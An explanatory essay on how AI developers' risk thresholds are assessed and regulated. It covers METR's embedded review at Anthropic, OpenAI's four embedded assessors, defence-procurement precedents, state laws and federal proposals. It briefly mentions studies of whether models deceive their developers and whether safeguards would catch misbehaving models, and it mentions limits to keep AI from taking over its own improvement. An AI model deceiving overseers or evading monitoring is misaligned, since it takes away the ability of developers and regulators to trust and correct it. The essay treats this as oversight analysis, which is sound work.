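The Defense Department has tried combining self-assessment with outside certification for its suppliers' cybersecurity. From the end of 2017, contractors that held sensitive but unclassified information had to meet 110 security requirements, and the department mostly relied on their own word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general audited a small number of contractors and found that they did not consistently meet the requirements.

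One case shows how large the gap could be. Suppliers give themselves a score from −203 to 110, where 110 means they meet every requirement. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. According to the US Justice Department, an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. The company did not correct the figure until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it, and it paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the matter. One case that prosecutors chose to pursue can't show how common such gaps are. The outside assessor got the score right in this case, but the finding had no effect for eleven months because only the company knew about it.

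The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has had three levels since a redesign in 2021. Contractors assess themselves at level 1, and the government assesses them at level 3. At level 2, which covers the 110 requirements, some contracts accept a self-assessment and others require a certificate from an accredited outside firm. The department began putting CMMC into contracts on November 10, 2025, mostly with self-assessments, and scheduled wider use of outside certificates for a year later. Contractors still choose and pay the firm that certifies them, but it can't be one that recently advised them on how to pass.

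### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI companies have no licensed assessors to choose from, and the arrangements have so far varied between reviews. The non-profit METR has reviewed parts of two of Anthropic's risk reports.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report relied on the report and some private material. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's staff survey, and also found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

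A reviewer who works from a company's report will struggle to find problems that the company has missed. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers that it had previously missed, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

From August 12 to October 29, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that they reviewed data on computing power, staffing, and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

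The estimate is fairly uncertain. It rests largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

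METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI. Both judgments are relevant to whether Anthropic had met its threshold for AI research.

### What the August report had left out

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

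METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording, "less than two", was consistent with that number, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. If the threshold is two, a company just under it can truthfully say it is below the threshold, and readers will probably imagine a larger margin.

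METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but objected to how the company had described its distance from the threshold. No outsider could have raised this objection without seeing the report's private version, so the review is good evidence that an assessor with access can correct a company's account.

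The correction was slow. METR published its findings on November 5, twelve weeks after the risk report. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's conclusions, so it would have seen them in advance, and they may have influenced the declaration. But Anthropic had already warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold, and securities law gave it a separate reason to disclose.

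People with the same evidence can still disagree about whether a company has crossed a line. Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it, based on METR's public findings and the wording of Anthropic's policy. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

### Conclusions without the evidence

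Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. METR says that its staff could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

This is a good reason for the redactions, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help its rivals do the same. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the most important steps in the argument. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have drawn a different conclusion from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing material includes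 the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration will continue. He repeats a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, a kind of disclosure that readers of old CMM ratings did not have.

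METR is reasonably independent, but not completely. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free tokens (the units in which companies meter the use of their models), which it used mostly for data analysis. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it probably hadn't set out to find that result. However, METR depends on companies for access. A company that dislikes a finding could offer less next time, and an assessor has to keep that in mind even if nobody mentions it.

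### When Anthropic has to accept a reviewer

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review in two cases. The first is when a risk report both covers a model that the company has concluded is over the AI research threshold and has a public version so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, asks for one.

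Anthropic decides whether a model is over the threshold, so it could avoid a compulsory review under the first condition by not declaring that a model is over it. The second condition is harder to avoid. Any one of the chief executive, the official responsible for the policy, the board or the Trust can decide that the redactions are significant, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted report and could complain. The November declaration described what the company expected and did not name a model, so it is unclear whether it met the first condition. But Anthropic promises an outside review anyway in its plan for that threshold.

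Anthropic selects the reviewers in consultation with its board and must get the Trust's approval. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and the people who do the work may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The policy also rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Reviewers receive a nearly complete report and have 30 days to comment. They may criticise the redactions and the company's conduct, as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

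On paper, these terms are stricter than the CMM's ever were, mainly because someone other than the company's managers has to approve the reviewer. Anthropic describes the process as an experiment, and its terms have changed quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed that whole review, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot block METR's conclusions under the arrangement it announced in October, which gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can still require some redactions.

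Anthropic has a more conventional arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, although it said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client. But it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has some interest in customers believing that the models are safe.

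### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the arrangements fell well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

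Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agrees that its access to OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week pilot in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, a selection of OpenAI's internal tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact other results. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

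Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

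These restrictions would matter most if something had gone wrong. One assessor caught coached staff at a software company by choosing new people to question at short notice, which Apollo could not easily do at OpenAI. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

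Goodfire will instead study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The table compares several of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses | What assessors see | Who may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMM before the reforms | The company | The company, which could use its own staff | A sample of projects | The company |
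| CMMI from version 1.2 | The company | The company, but the leader must be an outsider | A sample of projects, which the company must disclose | The company, once the institute accepts the result |
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | No fee; Anthropic supplied tokens | Anthropic | Internal data on models, computing and staffing; about 15 interviews | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI, which approves each person | A few models, selected tests and transcripts | Transluce, on released models only and after redactions |

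The AI arrangements look better than the CMM's on payment and publication, but the companies still choose their assessors. Refusing a fee may not remove an assessor's incentive to please the company, because an unpaid assessor can want access again the next year as much as a paid one wants another fee.

The most useful protection may be the assessor's right to report what the company refused. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions, and Apollo can say when OpenAI would not confirm something. A company can still refuse, but the assessor can disclose the refusal, whereas a software company could discard a low rating without anyone reporting it.

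The choice of subject limits OpenAI's programme more than any of these terms. The first assessments cover whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them if they didn't. None of the published plans includes an outside check on whether a model has reached High or Critical, so if OpenAI failed to notice or disclose that one had, these four teams would find out only by accident. Transluce's pilot was due to start in early December, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment of the same kind in early 2027.

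## Do regulators act on the levels companies set?

Outside assessors can correct a company's account of its models, but unlike governments, they can't stop a release or make rivals match the company's safeguards. Anthropic once hoped that governments would act when models reached its capability thresholds.

### A level that Congress wrote into law

In January 2006 Congress made technology readiness level (TRL) 6, which requires technology to be "demonstrated in a relevant environment", binding on the US Defense Department. Under the 2016 text of the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs*, a major weapons programme could not get Milestone B approval, which lets it enter system development, until the official in charge of the decision certified in those words that its technology had been demonstrated.

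The official could waive the rule to meet critical national security objectives, but could not delegate the certification or the waiver. After a waiver, until the programme met the requirements, its budget documents had to include a prominent statement that it had not met them. There seems to be no published count of these waivers, so it is hard to know how often the rule held a programme back.

Congress relaxed the rule in December 2024. Under the current text of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the official only has to confirm having considered 15 factors, including whether the technology has been demonstrated in a relevant environment. Congress removed the waiver at the same time, presumably because an official who only has to consider the factors doesn't need one. An official who thinks the plans are sound can now apparently approve a programme at TRL 4.

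The level still has some force. The official must send Congress's defence committees a written record within 15 days and explain the decision if the committees ask. The U.S. Code's *Independent technical risk assessments* also requires the department to obtain an independent assessment that identifies any critical technology not yet demonstrated in a relevant environment.

Congress has amended this part of the law more than a dozen times but has kept the phrase about a relevant environment each time. Neither the department nor the companies that build the weapons can change that phrase.

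### Laws that enforce a company's own levels

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all require the largest developers to have a safety framework, but none sets a common capability threshold.

| Law | What it requires | Who defines the levels | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | The company publishes a framework that describes its thresholds, tests and safeguards, and follows it | The company | In force since January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
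| RAISE Act | The company publishes and follows a similar framework, and reports serious incidents within 72 hours | The company | Signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | The company defines measurable risk tiers and gives its framework to the EU's AI Office | The company, within rules about what a tier must look like | A voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against these developers since August 2026 |

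The EU's code goes furthest towards a shared scale. It requires every company to cover four risks, including chemical and biological weapons, and to set tiers that refer to what a model can do. For each risk, at least one tier must be beyond the company's current model. This should stop a company from writing a scale whose top tier its model has already reached, but two companies can still set their tiers at different levels of capability.

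SB 53 can make a company's promise enforceable, but the first public dispute under the law showed that enforcement may be difficult. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity, without some of the safeguards against misbehaviour that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, would have had to decide what OpenAI meant by the wording. No penalty appears to have followed.

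The law may not cover the thresholds the public knows best. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework and says it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. A regulator in California would therefore probably start with Anthropic's compliance framework. If the two documents differ, Anthropic could miss a goal in its policy without breaking the law.

A company can also rewrite its levels. Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI research four times, and a law that requires a company to follow its current framework would have enforced each version in turn. The weapons rule changed only when Congress voted to change it.

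Companies have complained about this arrangement. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks, and asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on capabilities. In the meantime, OpenAI is backing state laws that it hopes will converge on a common baseline that Congress can adopt. By September it had supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a law in Illinois. It had also endorsed two California bills, then awaiting the governor's decision, about who may assess AI companies. The California bills could make ratings more reliable, but companies would still set the levels.

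Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January.

### Three companies' thresholds for biological weapons

A legislator who wanted a common level could start from the levels companies already use. Biological weapons are a good test because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for them. The table uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

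| Threshold | Trigger | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections or stronger ones |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | The model can replace rare specialists, so a well-funded team could create and use a new weapon that does as much damage as COVID-19 | Anthropic applies protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advises policymakers on the most worrying threats |
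| OpenAI, High | The model gives novices with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes a biological threat's whole production cycle without human help | OpenAI needs safeguards during development, and must halt until it has specified them |
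| Google DeepMind, first level | The model gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to add severe harm | A company body must accept the safety argument before release, and security should be at about level 2 on RAND's scale |

Anthropic's first threshold and OpenAI's High threshold are similar enough that a regulator could probably replace both with one definition. The higher thresholds differ much more. A model that could produce a known virus from start to finish without human help would be Critical at OpenAI, which would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The same model would cross only the first threshold at Anthropic, because the virus isn't new, and the company would keep the protections it already has.

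Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources, while the other two companies' lower thresholds describe them by their training. A well-funded group of beginners would count as novices at OpenAI but might have too many resources to fit the description in Google DeepMind's level. If a Google model has not reached that level, a regulator cannot infer that it would be below High at OpenAI.

The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI's High level uses the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. Since the 2023 models could already give some help, the same new model would seem to add less by Anthropic's measure.

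Even if a regulator matched the triggers across companies, the consequences would differ. A rule requiring every company to follow its own plan at a given level would stop development at one company and extend a set of filters at another. The company with the stricter plan would have a reason to loosen it.

### What governments did in 2026

The most forceful known US intervention came before any company had declared its highest level. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give the government a preview of its latest models. OpenAI had not then rated any model above High for cybersecurity.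 Officials may have known about OpenAI's ratings, but they evidently did not wait for it to rate a model Critical, its highest level, before intervening.

On August 3 the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not publish the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials could use a secret scale to decide which models to examine, but companies can't plan around levels they haven't seen.

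Four days later OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical, and on September 1 it confirmed the rating. No public order or formal government review appears to have followed, and Axios attributes the safeguards and the slower release to OpenAI.

This is only weak evidence that officials ignored the level. OpenAI had already promised the government previews, so officials may have examined Astra in private. The company had also restricted the model on its own, which left them less to demand. But any effect the Critical label had on the US government isn't visible to the public.

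The label had a clearer effect on OpenAI's lobbying. Eight days after the confirmation, Lehane cited Astra's capabilities as a reason for new laws. He said the recent jump in what models could do had led OpenAI to reconsider some California bills it had previously declined to endorse. A company might therefore use its own rating to persuade legislators, roughly as Anthropic had planned. It was also the company that decided, later that month, not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

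These events partly support Anthropic's conclusion in February that government action had been slow, that politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level. Anthropic called government engagement a long-term project that was "not something that is happening organically" as models crossed thresholds. It blamed both the political climate and its own ambiguous test results. Astra makes the political explanation more plausible, because the evidence for its rating was unusually clear and still drew no visible response.

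However, the request over GPT-5.6 shows that the government can act quickly when it is worried. Officials had a specific fear about one model, and apparently did not need the industry to agree on a level first. Anthropic's assessment, written four months earlier, may therefore have been right about thresholds but too pessimistic about governments.

If officials slow one company's model because they are worried, without pointing to a published level, its rivals can't tell whether theirs will be next, and the company can't easily show that it received equal treatment. The Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, is formally an independent division, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A published level would at least let outsiders notice if the government treated a favoured company more gently.

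### Promises that depend on rivals

Without a regulator to set a common minimum, companies have added clauses to their policies that depend on what their rivals do. Some of these clauses let a company weaken its safeguards if others do not have them, and some commit it to stronger safeguards if others adopt them too.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind says more generally that whether it adopts its safeguards may depend on other companies adopting similar ones.

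The argument for such a clause is that safeguards on one model do little good if attackers can get the same help from another. This is reasonable for a single company, but the argument can spread. If one careless company releases a dangerous model, a second can say that relaxing its own safeguards adds little risk, and a third can then say the same, citing the first two. Each may be right that it adds little risk, but attackers end up with three models to try, and they may get past the safeguards on one even if those on the others would have stopped them.

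A clause that lets a company lower its safeguards also weakens laws that enforce the company's own framework. A company that uses the clause is presumably still following its framework, so a regulator in California might have no violation to pursue.

Anthropic's policy now has a clause of the second kind. The company won't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, but it has made some commitments to stay in line with them when it can be "confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". This fits the two-lab game, where adding safeguards is worthwhile only if the other lab is likely to add them too.

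Anthropic would find it hard to become confident that all its relevant rivals meet the recommendations. Suppose it has four such rivals and is 90 percent sure of each. If its doubts about them are independent, it is only about 66 percent sure of all four (0.9⁴). Each rival with a similar clause would have the same problem, so five companies that all want stronger safeguards could wait for one another indefinitely. A regulator that inspected all five could solve this by telling each company what the others were doing, even without threatening a fine.

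That regulator would need a shared definition of "the same", and the companies' thresholds for biological weapons don't provide one. In its recommendations, Anthropic asks for a strong argument that risks are low, so the regulator would also have to compare arguments.

Another of Anthropic's recommendations would reward governments for joining a shared system. At the threshold for AI research, Anthropic says a company should protect its models against the strongest attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies and countries inside the regime would not have to guard against theft by one another. Security could become cheaper as more countries joined, but only if each believed that the others had stopped stealing.

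### Anthropic's proposals for federal law

In February Anthropic promised to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", meaning policies that become stricter as risks increase. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed the Advanced AI Framework, which may be this ladder under a different name. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the framework as a roadmap from transparency and independent evaluation to government power to block or deter dangerous releases.

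The proposal would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a safety framework and certify every year that they had followed it. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it. The evaluator would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research.

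A government agency could then act in four situations: if the company had not completed the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Anthropic suggests fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixes the problem, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use.

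Computing power and money determine which companies are covered, and a finding of significant risk determines when the agency can act, so none of this requires a common capability level. Anthropic says only that a capability threshold might make sense later, as the computing power needed to train dangerous models falls. Until then, a company that earned $400 million and spent $800 million on research would be exempt no matter how dangerous its model was.

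The proposal's lack of shared levels would matter once the agency had to treat companies equally. Anthropic wants the agency to hold "all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards", and would let companies challenge its decisions in court. A company whose model the agency had blocked would point to a rival's model and call it equivalent. The agency would need a common way to compare them, and its lawyers would probably end up writing the shared levels themselves.

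To prevent overreach, Anthropic offers legislators the option of barring the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, so that it could act only on the listed violations. This would protect companies from political pressure, but it would make the agency depend on what companies and their evaluators chose to report. If both said a risk was low and the agency's scientists disagreed, the agency could do little as long as the reports were complete and the evaluator was sound. It would help if the government rated evaluators and assigned the best ones at random, as Anthropic suggests, because a company could no longer look for a lenient one.

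Anthropic later circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. It did not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. A level declared in advance would be little help in meeting that test, because reaching a threshold shows what a model could do but does not establish that a catastrophe is imminent.

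Anthropic's chief executive made a broader proposal at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. Of these, the speed limits would most need a common measure of progress. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a possible model, but two companies could easily estimate its baseline differently.

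Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). One reason for suspicion is that rules written by a leading company may suit that company. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and admits outside evaluators, so its proposals would be easier for it to follow than for a rival that does neither. The proposals could still be right, but this gives legislators a reason to choose the levels themselves.

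### OpenAI's call for a common measure

OpenAI has come closer to proposing a shared scale. In September it outlined common measurements and incident reporting in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared measure. On November 30 the company's leaders took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*.

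OpenAI proposes two principles. One is to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The other is that a company should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argues that the rules have to be shared, because otherwise cautious companies fall behind.

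Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns probabilities to what might come next. If the words that actually appear had probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For example, if a model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity on those two words is 4, meaning its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum score.

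A regulator might like this measure because it is cheap to calculate, doesn't require anyone to handle dangerous materials, and could avoid the long delays of laboratory trials. Its scores can also keep falling after models have passed every exam. But *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from letting a model reason step by step.

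One reason is that models don't all divide text the same way. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. The first treats it as one unit and scores 16. The second splits it into two pieces, gives each a probability of 1/4, and scores 4. The second model looks far more capable, although both predicted the word equally well. Testers can fix this by calculating the score per character on the same text.

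Choosing the text is harder. If it is public, a company may have trained its model on it, which would lower the score. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own internal code, which avoids this problem, but Faisal points out that outsiders can't verify those scores. An independent body could keep a text secret and test every company's models on it.

Perplexity would still be a poor guide to particular dangers. Two models could predict text equally well while only one had learned to break into computers. A company close to the limit could also stop improving its model's predictions and work on reasoning or tools instead, and the model would become more dangerous without crossing the limit. OpenAI suggests using other evaluations as well, which would help, but these raise the same problems of definition as the existing thresholds.

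Commentators have mostly objected to what the proposal leaves out. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey, or what would happen to companies that don't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since a duty to demonstrate safeguards would restrict companies even if the limits moved. But the criticism is fair when applied to the limits themselves, because nobody can coordinate around a number that OpenAI hasn't named.

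Faisal adds that the post does not mention governments. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules less than three months earlier, so it probably still wants them. Its September statement also described industry standards as an addition to the law. If companies voluntarily agreed on a first limit, a regulator could adopt it later, much as the US Defense Department adopted NASA's levels.

### What would show that levels move regulators

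The clearest evidence would be a regulator delaying a release against the company's wishes and giving the model's level as the reason. The company's own caution, which can explain most of what happened to Astra, could not explain such a delay. The request over GPT-5.6 would also be evidence if records showed that OpenAI's rating had prompted it, so the government's correspondence from June would be worth publishing.

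How a regulator treats other companies would be almost as informative. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical, a government that took the level seriously would have wanted to know whether Anthropic's and Google's best models could do the same things. If officials respond to the next declaration by testing rivals' models against the same definition, the declaration will have had the effect Anthropic hoped for in 2023. But if they deal only with the company that made it, other companies will learn not to declare their own models' levels.

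Outsiders could also compare how officials treat models just above and just below a threshold. The treatment should differ if officials act on levels, but not by much if they respond mainly to news coverage or a company's political connections. There have been far too few cases to run this test, and the White House would first have to publish its evaluation framework.

Congress could settle part of the question sooner by writing a risk threshold into law. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper by the research institute IAPS that compares Anthropic's first policy with British government guidance, recommends that companies define verifiable risk thresholds. Congress could perhaps start with a threshold for helping novices make known biological weapons, where Anthropic and OpenAI already nearly agree. It would then have to choose between the approach of the 2006 weapons rule, which required an official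 to certify that a programme had reached the level, and that of the 2024 version, which requires the official only to have considered the level.
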